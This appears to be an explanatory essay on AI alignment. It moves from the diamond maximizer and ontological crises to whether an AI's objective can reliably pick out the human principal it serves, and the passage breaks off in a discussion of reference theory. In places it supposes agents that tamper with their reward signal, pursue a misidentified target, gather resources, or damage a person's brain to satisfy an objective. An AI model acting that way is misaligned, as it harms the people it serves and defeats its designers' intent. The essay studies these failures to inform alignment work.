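# The diamond maximizer and the problem of specifying which human an AI should serve

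## The diamond maximizer and how its goal fails

The diamond maximizer is an imagined agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. It is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The agent starts with a model of physics in which atoms are fundamental. When it later learns that they are not, its goal may no longer refer to what its makers meant.

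If an AI can lose track of diamond when its model of physics changes, it might also lose track of a person its goal refers to. Suppose engineers build an assistant for a woman named Alice and give it the objective "do what Alice wants". Alice is its principal, the person whose instructions or wishes it should follow. This aim is usually called intent alignment, in which the AI tries to do what its principal wants and nobody has to give it correct values of its own. The part of the objective that picks Alice out from everything else in the world is the pointer.

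A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent with a utility function takes the available action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is given the action. To work out the probabilities, the agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. Every world model has an ontology, meaning the kinds of things the model represents as existing. One model might contain atoms, another fields, and the ones people carry around in their heads contain chairs, debts and other people. Whoever writes a utility function has to define it in terms of the things in some ontology.

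### Why diamond

In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a computer program that would produce about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The puzzle allows unlimited computing power, so nobody can blame a failure on slow hardware. Diamond also looks easy to define, so a vague goal doesn't seem to explain a failure either. If a program for making people flourish went wrong, we would naturally suspect the goal, because philosophers have long failed to define flourishing.

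Yudkowsky defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and diamond as carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. An early version of the definition required three carbon neighbours instead of four, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether that was right. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, not diamond.

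Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion entry on the explanatory website where Yudkowsky posted the puzzle, separates two difficulties that remain after the number is corrected. The first is that the programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can say that carbon has six protons and that protons are made of quarks, but they can't explain what quarks are made of. The second difficulty would remain even if they knew all of physics, because they would still have to find diamond inside the agent's model, which looks from the outside like ones and zeroes. A tutorial on the same problem, *ontology identification*, describes a programmer who holds graphite and then a diamond up to the AI's webcam and notes which parts of the model respond. The AI then reorganises its model to save computation, which makes the notes useless.

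### An agent that can imagine only atoms

The standard example of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that take in its actions and predict what it will sense and how much reward it will receive. AIXI starts by giving simpler programs more probability, updates these probabilities on evidence, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

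Programmers cannot give AIXI the goal of maximizing diamond. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program, and the programmers can read off the next webcam image it predicts because they know what its output represents. But they have no general rule for reading off how much diamond exists according to the hypothesis, because the inside of the program could look like anything. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds does not help either, because it would take control of its own webcam and show itself pictures.

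Arbital therefore considers a more restrictive setup, in which the programmers know about atoms but have not yet discovered nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build an agent whose every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, up to 10^100 of them in the tutorial's version. All the simulations share one format, which represents each atom as an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function then only has to count the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

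The setup assumes that the programmers' classical physics has enough patches to reproduce every experiment they know about, and that they have a fixed rule for predicting what the agent will see from simulated light falling on a simulated webcam. For each action, the agent calculates how much diamond would result in every atomic universe it still considers possible, weights those amounts by probability and adds them up. It then picks the action with the highest total. This method would work if the world were made of classical atoms.

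Because our world is quantum, the agent eventually sees experimental results that no ordinary arrangement of classical atoms would produce. A physicist would then give up on classical atoms, but the agent has no other hypotheses, so it looks for the simplest universe of classical atoms that predicts the results in detail. That universe probably contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the output to the agent's webcam. This explanation would be absurd to anyone with a wider choice of hypotheses, but it is the best one available to the agent.

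Under the new hypothesis, everything the agent sees is data inside a simulation, so the diamonds in a jeweller's window contain no type-6 objects. The only carbon that the utility function can count is outside the simulation, in the universe that houses the giant computer, and the agent will choose its actions to increase the amount of diamond there. According to Arbital, it is hard to say what such an agent would do. There is no particular reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

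The same failure can be described in a second way that is easier to quantify. Suppose the agent can consider quantum universes but keeps its old utility function, which looks for type-6 objects, finds none in a quantum universe and returns zero. Arbital points out that this agent behaves exactly like the one that could not imagine quantum universes, because giving every world in a class the same utility has the same effect on choice as giving the class no probability.

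As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that after seeing the evidence, the agent assigns a probability of one in a billion to atomic universes that contain the giant computer, and the rest to quantum universes. It can either build a diamond factory or send out a strange signal that, in the atomic universes, might prompt whoever runs the computer to make slightly more diamond.

| | Build the factory | Send the signal |
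|---|---|---|
| Diamond atoms made, if the world is quantum | 10^30 | 0 |
| Utility, if the world is quantum | 0 | 0 |
| Utility, if the world is atomic | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Expected utility | 0.000001000 | 0.000001001 |

The expected utility of the factory is (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 0 + 10⁻⁹ × 1,000, or one millionth. The signal's expected utility is a tenth of a percent higher, so the agent sends the signal and forgoes 10^30 atoms of diamond. Replacing the zeroes with another constant doesn't change the choice, because it adds the same amount to both expected utilities. Making the atomic universes less likely doesn't help either. If *p* is their share of the probability, and the two options tie in every other universe, the difference between the options is *p* × (1,001 − 1,000), which stays positive however small *p* gets.

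An agent in this condition could still be dangerous. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project, including one that makes sense only in a billionth of the possible worlds. An agent that cares only about such a project has every reason to collect them.

Programmers today know about quantum mechanics, so they would not make this exact mistake. The Arbital entry replies that physicists have treated quantum fields as fundamental for only about a century, and something else may lie underneath. Its second reply is stronger because it does not depend on future discoveries in physics.

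A real agent, with limited computing power, would model the world at several levels of detail rather than atom by atom, using wings to reason about aerodynamics and atoms to reason about chemistry. It would also revise this model constantly. It would likely find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and after either change, a utility function defined over the old representation would no longer track diamonds.

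### Rebinding and carbon-14

The programmers wanted the agent to study the evidence for nuclei, switch to a nuclear model, conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and go back to making diamond. Attaching the terms of an old goal to things in a new world model is called rebinding. Chemists did this without trouble, but stating a general rule for it is harder, and according to an Arbital entry from around 2015, no candidate formula was known.

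Carbon-14 shows why a rule is hard to find. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. A carbon-14 nucleus has six protons and eight neutrons, which makes it heavier but doesn't change its chemistry or its bonds. (The tutorial calls it the second most common form of carbon, which is actually carbon-13, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) The atoms-only programmers never specified whether a lattice of carbon-14 counts as diamond, because they had not heard of neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing "any number of neutrons", but he knew about isotopes when he wrote it.

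The agent can know everything about carbon-14 and still have to decide whether to care about it. In Arbital's comparison, people who have only ever met humans and rocks can use the category "person" without difficulty. Once they learn that minds have parts, and that a chimpanzee has some of those parts but not others, they have to decide how much a chimpanzee matters, which their old category leaves open. A rule for rebinding therefore includes value judgments, whether or not its author noticed making them. Arbital proposes that the agent ask its programmers when the new model contains several candidates for what a term refers to, but the term "programmer" can also lose its clear referent.

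### De Blanc's corridor

Arbital's remark about the lack of candidate formulas is slightly unfair to Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which had proposed a method that works, at least for very small worlds. An ontological crisis, a term taken from the paper's title, occurs when an agent's goal is stated in terms that its new world model no longer contains. De Blanc's example is an agent with a classical model of physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. When it acquires a quantum model, which may not include atoms, it can no longer tell which states are warm.

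An agent can avoid this problem if its goal concerns only its own sensations, as AIXI's does, because the list of possible sensations stays the same however the agent's theory of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc's method keeps the old utility function, U₀, unchanged and translates states of the new model into states of the old one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to an old state, or to a probability distribution over old states where no single state fits. The utility of a new state *s* is then U₀(φ(*s*)), or the average of U₀ over the distribution.

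Everything depends on finding a good φ, and de Blanc wants the structure of the two models to determine it, so that the names of the states play no part. In each model, a table T gives the probability of moving from one state to another for each action, and a table A gives the probability of each sensation in each state. De Blanc pairs φ with a second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, that leads from old states to new ones. Now start from a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

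φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict roughly the same sensations, so that A₀ φ ≈ A₁. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the sum of the mismatches.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points because it tends to get stuck in local optima. In the best result, the two end cells of the new corridor map to the old end cells, the second cell maps to the old second, and the fourth maps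 to the old third. The middle cell, which has no counterpart, splits almost evenly between the old second and third, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility function gives 1 to the right-hand cell and 0 to all the others, so the agent still walks to the right end.

The goal in this example is an easy case because the ends of corridors are easy to recognise. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. The same map then gives the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. The agent still has a sensible place to go, but it also values the middle of the corridor about half as much as its target, which nobody who wrote the original goal specified. This is the carbon-14 question again, except that the map answers it with a number. That number reflects how well the two models line up, and it would match what the programmers wanted only by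 luck.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite list of states, and becomes computationally infeasible when the list is long. It also inherits the coarseness of the old model. Suppose an agent wants to get as far along a line as possible, and it once divided the line into ten places but now divides it into a hundred. The translated utility rises in only ten steps, so the agent has no reason to prefer one place over another within the same step.

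A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection to de Blanc's approach. The commenter argued that if programmers write an agent's prior (its starting probabilities over hypotheses) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It will either grow increasingly confused or, if the prior is rich enough, model the new evidence using the concepts it already has. Its utility function still applies in both cases, so no crisis occurs.

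This is correct about the atoms-only agent, which does that when it comes to believe in the giant computer. The crisis arises for de Blanc's agent, which replaces one ontology with another and then has to translate its goal. But even if the objection is right, the people who wanted diamond may not get it. The commenter granted that a utility function written by hand may stop corresponding to reality in the intended way, and an agent can pursue the wrong thing without detecting a problem.

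Another comment, below Arbital's entry, dismisses the puzzle as an artifact of the toy example. It argues that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition into a hand-built model of the world, which everybody agrees won't work for any goal that matters. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, but it doesn't address what happens to a concept that the agent has learned for itself, and an AI that serves Alice would almost certainly have learned its concept of her.

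### No match, wrong match, several matches

A pointer, whether to diamond or to Alice, can fail in three ways when the world model changes.

The pointer has no match when nothing in the new model fits it. For example, a utility function that searches a quantum universe for type-6 objects finds none, so it returns the same number whatever the agent does. The agent may still act, as the factory and the signal show, because any remaining hypothesis in which the pointer fits can determine what it does.

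A wrong match occurs when the pointer fits something other than what its designers meant. For example, the carbon around the giant computer satisfies the atoms-only definition. This failure is harder to notice from the outside than one where the agent has nothing left to pursue, because here the agent has a definite goal and pursues it competently.

When several things in the new model fit the old goal, the goal does not determine which one to pursue. For example, "carbon" could mean carbon-12 alone or carbon-12 together with carbon-14. The agent can pick one reading, spread its efforts across both as the corridor map does, or ask somebody which one they meant.

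## The same argument with a human in place of the diamond

Nobody plans to build a diamond maximizer, but several alignment researchers have argued that engineers should build something like Alice's assistant.

### Why name a person at all

The alternative is to build an AI with good values of its own, which requires somebody to work out what is good. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argued that no short answer is enough. Someone who wants a relative rescued from a fire cares about the relative's life, health and state of mind, and about whether the family dog dies in the process, and would trade these against one another in ways that nobody has written down. He concluded that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality".

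An objective that names a person can be much smaller than one that spells out what is good. Alice already has preferences, so the engineers can refer to her without describing them. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of them, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Spelling out what is good would take more than 33 answers, though nobody knows how many. This calculation assumes the AI's world model already contains a list of people to choose from.

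Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the usual definition of intent alignment: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", where *A* is the AI and *H* its operator. The definition does not specify which action is right. The AI has to work that out, as a human assistant would, and it may get it wrong. An assistant who buys apples for H in the mistaken belief that H prefers them to oranges is still trying to do what H wants.

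Developers could then launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, without first solving ethics. Seth Herd made this case at length in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). Herd wants the AI to act like a good employee, who repeats back which reports the boss wants before preparing them, and who doesn't arrange a month off for the boss without asking, even when quite sure the boss wants one. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd had come to think that making AGI follow instructions would be harder, but still probably easier than full value alignment.

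*CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (Harms, 2024) proposed that an AI's only basic goal should be corrigibility, roughly a readiness to let its principal correct it, modify it or shut it down. Harms considers this a far simpler target than human values, although the proposal's mathematical measure of corrigibility turned out not to work. Nayebi (2026) also presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality. A corrigible AI still needs to know whose corrections to accept.

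Even after an AI has found the right human, it is hard to specify what that person wants. According to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, people's goals are unsettled and open to manipulation, and it is very hard to draw a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them. Christiano also called "what H wants" a more problematic phrase than "trying". The definition takes H for granted, apart from a remark that asking whether an assistant is aligned with H may be meaningless if the assistant is too weak to recognise H.

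Herd comes closer to the problem by asking how an AI would identify its principals, how it would detect impostors, and what it should do if a principal is missing or dead. Herd had no good solutions and was unsure how severe these difficulties were. They are mostly security problems, in which the AI knows what kind of thing a principal is and must check that it has the right one. The diamond maximizer's difficulty would come earlier, because the AI might no longer know what kind of thing to check for.

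### The argument in three premises

The diamond maximizer could ask its programmers what counts as carbon, but Yudkowsky noticed that the instruction to ask them also has to use the terms of some ontology. If the instruction describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, an agent that has moved to quantum physics may look for its programmers and find only quantum fields. It would then need help identifying its programmers before it could ask them about carbon.

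Putting Alice in place of the programmers gives an argument against any objective that names a human:

1. The objective picks out the principal by a condition written in the terms of the AI's early ontology.
2. The AI will move to an ontology in which those terms are not basic.
3. No reliable rule carries the condition over from the old ontology to the new one.

Therefore the AI will serve nobody, or the wrong thing, or several things at once.

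The conclusion is slightly too strong. Without a reliable rule, the AI might still settle on Alice by luck, so the premises show only that nobody can count on it to serve her. That is still a problem for a system that people mean to rely on.

The three outcomes look different when the target is a person. If nothing fits the condition, the AI may act on some far-fetched hypothesis, as the atoms-only agent did. If the condition fits a stranger, the AI serves that stranger capably. If it fits several people, they may want incompatible things, a problem that doesn't arise with diamonds.

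Learning more would not lead the AI to correct these failures. Suppose Alice has an identical twin, Beth. An assistant that confuses them at the front door, like the one that bought apples, is trying to serve Alice but has a false belief, which better evidence will correct. But if the assistant's objective actually fits Beth, it need not have any false beliefs. It can know everything about both women, including which of them its engineers had in mind, and still serve Beth.

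On the most literal reading of premise 1, the condition is a physical description, like Yudkowsky's definition of diamond in terms of protons and bonds. Such a description appeals to engineers because a machine could check it without understanding anything about people.

### Physical descriptions of Alice

Suppose the engineers scan Alice at noon on the day they switch on the assistant, and define her as the atoms in the scan. She loses some of those atoms with her next breath. An adult has about 25 trillion red blood cells, according to *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging*. They last about 120 days, according to *The "telomereless" erythrocytes and telomere-length dependent erythropoiesis*, so her body replaces roughly 200 billion of them a day. Skin and the lining of the intestine renew themselves within days to months, and fat does so in about ten years. Cells also exchange water and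 proteins with their surroundings long before they die. Ten years later, most of the atoms in the scan will be in the air, the sea and other organisms, so an assistant that serves those atoms will no longer be serving a person.

The engineers could choose atoms that stay longer. Most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime, and the body never replaces tooth enamel. The engineers might define Alice as whoever has most of the carbon that was in her enamel at noon. That definition would handle metabolism for as long as she keeps her teeth, but it assumes that each atom has an identity that the AI can follow. Programmers can give every atom a serial number in the atoms-only model, but in quantum theory atoms may not have individual identities to number.

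The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains why, using the example of two particles of the same type and two boxes. In classical physics there are four equally likely arrangements: both particles in the left box, both in the right, or one in each, which can happen in two ways because the particles can swap places. So the chance of finding one in each box is 1/2. In quantum physics, swapping the particles does not produce a new arrangement, which the physicist Hermann Weyl summed up by saying that one cannot "demand an alibi of an electron". For the family of particles called bosons, that leaves three arrangements, and the chance falls to 1/3. Electrons, protons and neutrons belong to the other family, the fermions. No two fermions can share a state, so the only possible arrangement has one in each box.

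Many physicists and philosophers have concluded that such particles are not individuals. Krause and Arenhart defend this view in *Identical particles in quantum mechanics* (2020), which begins with a dialogue where an electron tells a girl named Alice that it is the one she spoke to before, on the grounds that nobody could tell any two electrons apart. In *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (2008), Yudkowsky used the same physics to argue that particular atoms can't be what makes somebody the same person over time.

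Dieks (2021), in *Identical Particles in Quantum Mechanics*, disagrees with the premise. Dieks argues that an electron at the South Pole and another at the North Pole are distinguishable because their states differ, and that physicists treat them that way in the laboratory. One team kept a single positron in a trap for three months and named it Priscilla. But Dieks accepts that after particles overlap and interact, there may be no fact about which is which. Dieks uses a comparison from Schrödinger to show how amounts can lack separate parts. If you pay a one-euro coin into an account that holds 100 euros, none of the resulting 101 euros is the one you paid in.

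The electrons in a living body constantly overlap and interact. A heavy nucleus locked into tooth enamel is a better candidate, and on Dieks's view an AI could probably follow one for years. But the AI would identify the nucleus by its path through space, so the engineers might as well trace the path of Alice's whole body. New physics does damage the definition by particular atoms, but metabolism had already made the simple version of that definition useless.

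Engineers can't specify Alice just by drawing a surface around her at noon and defining her as the body inside it, although this avoids the question of which atoms are which. When she gets up to make coffee, the surface contains air and part of a chair. To move the surface with her, the engineers must already know what counts as Alice. Even at noon, the surface encloses more than they meant to include. An adult body contains about 38 trillion bacterial cells and 30 trillion human ones, and Alice's may also contain a pacemaker or an unborn child. The definition also fails to distinguish Alice from her corpse, because if she dies in the chair, the same body is still inside the surface a minute later.

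Her genome moves with her and survives the replacement of her cells, but Beth has it too. The engineers could demand an exact match, since identical twins pick up a few genetic differences. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* cites a comparison of 381 pairs that differed by about 5.2 early mutations on average. Some pairs differed by more than 100, while the researchers found no such differences in others. But one person's cells also differ from each other. Ouwens, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *A characterization of postzygotic mutations identified in monozygotic twins*, sequenced two pairs of identical twins and found, in each pair, more than 1,700 candidates for mutations that had appeared after conception.

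An exact match would therefore exclude some of Alice's own cells, while a match loose enough to include them all might include Beth again. The engineers could use the most common version of each gene across Alice's body, which would distinguish most twins but not the pairs with no detectable difference. Matching genomes can also fail when no twin is involved. A blood sample in a hospital freezer has Alice's genome but no wishes. After a bone-marrow transplant, her blood cells would carry the donor's genome, so an assistant that relied on a blood test would mistake her for the donor.

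The most promising physical description of Alice is the organism continuous with the region she occupied at noon. The AI traces an unbroken path through space and time from her body in the chair to wherever that body is now. The description still picks out Alice as metabolism replaces her matter, because the replacement is gradual. It excludes Beth, who was in another room at noon and is therefore on a different path. People track one another in much the same way when they watch a friend cross a crowded station.

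But the path from Alice to her corpse is also continuous. The engineers can add that the organism must be alive, but then they have to decide how the assistant should treat a body on life support with no prospect of waking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists what makes something a person as a separate question, which a continuous path does not answer. It is also not obvious that the assistant should stop serving Alice when she dies, since she may have left a will.

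Paths can also divide. If Alice has a baby, the paths of both mother and child continue from the region she occupied while pregnant. If she gives a kidney to her brother, the kidney's path also continues from hers. A rule that follows the largest piece handles both cases, but it gives the wrong answer in a case philosophers often discuss, in which surgeons move Alice's brain into another body. The largest piece is then her old body. If the surgeons put somebody else's brain into it, the assistant will take orders from that person instead of from the woman who remembers being Alice.

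An engineer might reply that nobody transplants brains and that the real Alice has no twin. A combined description, such as "the living human with this genome whose body traces back to the one in this chair", would pick out the right woman for decades. This is a fair reply for an assistant of modest abilities. One weakness is that nobody has written out "living human" as a physical description, so the engineers are still relying on the everyday concept they were trying to do without.

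The other weakness is that a powerful agent can make rare cases common. If the objective rewards satisfying whoever has Alice's genome, the easiest plan may be to grow a clone who wants very little. The combined description rules out the clone, but the agent could still injure Alice's brain in a way that leaves her alive, genetically unchanged, continuous with the woman in the chair and content with anything.

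### The mother in the burning building

In Yudkowsky's wish essay, a device identifies the right person and still harms her. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, you are in a wheelchair, and you have an Outcome Pump, an unintelligent device that keeps resetting time until an outcome you specify occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you hold up a photograph of your mother's head and shoulders. The device finds the match in its scan of the surroundings, then extends the match to everything physically connected to it, to include the rest of her body. You ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

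Yudkowsky's point is that you asked for distance when you wanted your mother alive and well. But the pointer also contributed to the failure. It correctly identified her from a photograph, then kept tracking her body through the explosion and did not detect that she had died.

The essay then gives a more careful wish, which defines the mother as "the woman who shares half my genes and gave birth to me". Your mother's identical twin and your own daughter also share half your genes, but neither gave birth to you. The birth condition would have been enough by itself, since only one woman gave birth to you. Adding the genetic condition makes the definition worse, because no woman meets both conditions if your mother conceived with a donated egg. If the woman in the fire is your adoptive mother, the wish sends the device after a different woman.

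Yudkowsky also asks what you would want if a burning beam crushed your mother's head but left her body intact, or the reverse, and whether a frozen head is a person. These questions show how many values a simple wish leaves out. They also show that the words "my mother" don't specify an exact physical boundary, so somebody would have to choose one.

In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as a claim that AI would struggle to understand human values. The essay is about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much has to go into an AI's goals, regardless of what the AI can understand. The same distinction applies to a pointer. An AI may know who your mother is even though its objective contains only a photograph and a rule about connected matter.

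### Wentworth's flower

The same problem arises for things without minds, brains or family ties. In *Pointing to a Flower*, John Wentworth (2020) tried to specify a single flower, as the engineers tried to specify Alice. His example is a garden simulated molecule by molecule. A user outlines a flower at the start, and from then on a program must be able to list the particles in that flower or produce a picture of it without the background. The program should keep working as the flower grows, wilts, moves and replaces its molecules, but it may report an error once the flower has rotted away. Wentworth considered six simple definitions and found a counterexample to each.

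| The flower is... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the outline at the start | Most of them get replaced |
| whatever is inside the original outline | The flower moves |
| whatever looks like the original contents | It blooms or wilts, and other flowers look similar |
| an instance of a pattern that recurs in the data | There may be no other flowers |
| the dense region connected to the original one through space and time | Somebody dunks it in a bucket of water |
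| cells with roughly the original DNA, plus their immediate surroundings | A microscopy technique that expands the flower bursts the cells, yet it is the same flower |

Most of the same objections apply to specifying Alice. A search for whatever looks like her will miss her when she is eighty and will find Beth. Looking for a recurring pattern might let the AI identify human beings as a category, but not the particular human it should serve. The problem with the bucket of water also arises when Alice takes a bath.

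Wentworth's own proposal starts from the fact that most details of a flower make no difference to anything far away. Let *X* be everything about the flower down to its molecules, and *Y* everything at a distance. Noisy air molecules in between wash out nearly all the detail, so that only a summary, *f*(*X*), reaches the rest of the garden. The summary might include the flower's colour and outline, but not the positions of its cells. Once you know the summary, the remaining detail tells you nothing further about *Y*:

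P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Suppose the program's boundary stays put while the flower moves away. The flower's later state then counts as part of the distant world. Its cells keep roughly the same arrangement over time, so their starting positions predict a great deal about that later state, and the summary has to include them all. A boundary that follows the flower needs a much shorter summary. Wentworth therefore defines the flower by a boundary for which any small change would lengthen the summary.

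In theory, this deals with all six counterexamples. Molecules can come and go as long as the arrangement persists, and a similar flower has a different arrangement inside. A reader asked how the program would know that the user meant the flower and not a petal. Wentworth answered that a petal also has a good boundary of its own, and that the program can use the outline drawn at the start to tell which one the user meant. The north half of a flower has no such boundary, which fits with people not normally treating it as an object. Wentworth had not turned the idea into a precise procedure or tested it, and suggested trying it first on a wave, which moves along while the particles in it change.

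The proposal would handle Alice's metabolism, her walk to the kitchen and her twin, but it does less well with her death. Most of the fine structure of a body is still there an hour after the heart stops, and an embalmer can preserve much of it for years, so the boundary would keep following the corpse. That is acceptable for a flower, but an assistant needs a principal who can want something, and Alice stops wanting things long before her structure is gone.

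On this version of the argument, a person is harder to specify than a diamond. The definition of diamond failed only when the agent's world model changed, but the physical descriptions of Alice fail even in the world as the engineers already understand it, for reasons they could list when they wrote them. The argument therefore barely depends on premises 2 and 3.

But this is a problem only for pointers written as physical descriptions. Wentworth's boundary already differs from these, since it doesn't refer to atoms or genes and could in principle apply to a world model built from other parts. Alice's friends find her without any definition. It is still unclear whether an AI's pointer to her has to be a physical description.

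## Naming an individual and defining a substance

Each physical description of Alice set a condition, and failed because something else met it or because Alice stopped meeting it. Premise 1 assumes that an objective has to contain such a condition. Most people who talk about Alice don't have one. Her dentist's receptionist may believe two things about her, one of them false, and still be talking about her and not Beth. Since the early 1970s, many philosophers have held that names normally work this way and can refer to someone without standing for a description of her.

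### How a name keeps its bearer

On the older view, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. For the logician Kurt Gödel, the description might be "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, imagined that a man called Schmidt had actually produced the proof. If the older view is right, people who know only that description are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke accepted that somebody alone in a room could decide to use the name that way, but he thought most of us don't.

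In his account, parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. A speaker at the far end of this chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. The actual chain determines whom the name refers to, whatever the speaker believes about it. If you learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator but misremember and think you got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, you are still referring to the orator.

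The chain also helps determine which Alice is meant when many women have that name. In *Semantics and the Ambiguity of Proper Names*, Michael Devitt asked what makes a use of "John" designate one John out of millions, and based his answer on the causal theory of names. On that theory, a use of "Alice" refers to the Alice to whom that use traces back.

Kripke added that, at each link, whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. If you like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of it is causally connected to the emperor, but you are not referring to him. Kripke suspected that "Santa Claus" had stopped referring to a real saint in some such way. He declined to call this a theory, partly because he felt too lazy to work out exact conditions.

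The chain begins with what Kripke called an initial baptism, in which somebody names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, for example as the star at certain coordinates. The description is needed only once, to fix what the name refers to. The thing keeps its name even if it later stops fitting the description.

Suppose the engineers baptize Alice at noon as "the woman in this chair", and she gets up a minute later. An objective to serve whoever is in the chair no longer picks her out, but the name still refers to her because nobody needs to apply the description again. This remains true if the AI's theory of physics changes. Premise 3 requires a rule for translating the old condition into the new ontology, whereas a baptism only requires that the condition fitted Alice at noon. An AI with a better theory can then investigate what was in the chair at noon.

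Kripke imagined discovering that an optical illusion had made gold look yellow when it is actually blue. He thought the newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. In the same way, an AI that stopped believing in atoms would have learned something new about Alice.

### Water, gold and diamond

Hilary Putnam extended this account to substances, first in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and then at greater length in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. His best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. At normal temperatures nobody can tell XYZ from water without chemistry. In 1750, when neither planet had the necessary chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts. Yet the word "water" referred to H₂O when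 the man on Earth used it and to XYZ when his double did. Putnam concluded that "meanings" just "ain't in the head".

The difference comes from the samples around each speaker. Somebody who points at a glass and says "this liquid is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Putnam wrote this out as a rule, which in simplified form is:

In every possible world, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in the actual world.

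The rule refers to the actual world because the standard is whatever liquid was really in the glass. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of research. Chemistry can therefore change which samples people call water without changing what the word refers to. Under the rule, the speaker would withdraw the definition if the glass turned out to contain gin.

Putnam claimed that "gold" has referred to the same metal for two thousand years, although the tests for it have changed completely. If Archimedes called a lump gold because it passed all the tests of his day, but it had a different inner structure from gold, he was wrong. One could object that this judges Archimedes by our theory instead of his own. Putnam replied that we could show him experiments. If the lump separated into two metals when melted, he would begin to doubt that it was gold, even without learning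 any modern chemistry.

This account isn't specific to liquids or gold, so it should work for "diamond" too. The programmers could hold up a diamond ring and define diamond as whatever is the same mineral as its stone. Suppose the atoms-only agent had this goal and came to believe its surroundings were a simulation inside a giant computer. It would conclude that the stone was part of the simulation, so other diamonds in the simulation were the same mineral as the stone and the carbon outside the computer was not. The agent would have a false theory of physics, but it would still want to make diamonds here.

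The original agent failed because its goal was defined in terms of atoms. A goal based on a sample avoids that failure, but the agent still needs a working test for "the same mineral". Putnam explained sameness as having the same important physical properties, and somebody has to decide which properties are important. For example, a lattice of carbon-14 has the same chemistry as the stone in the ring but weighs more. *Externalism without Essentialism* discusses what Kripke thought would happen if about half of the original samples of gold had belonged to one kind and half to another. People might have said there were two kinds of gold, or they might have dropped the word, and the samples would not have settled which.

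### Pointing once and pointing every time

"This" and "I" seem to involve even less description than names do. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, noted that "I" has a rule for its use, by which it refers to whoever is speaking. But the rule only determines the referent and is not part of what the speaker says. Suppose Alice says "I might never have existed". To judge whether she is right, we imagine a world without Alice, and we don't look for whoever is speaking in that world. Kaplan pictured what she says as containing Alice herself rather than a description of her.

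An engineer could easily confuse the two uses of a rule. An assistant told to serve "the person in this chair" might check the chair every time it acts, so Beth would become its principal by sitting down. Or it might check the chair once, at noon, and keep serving whoever was in it then. Only the second use resembles Kaplan's direct reference.

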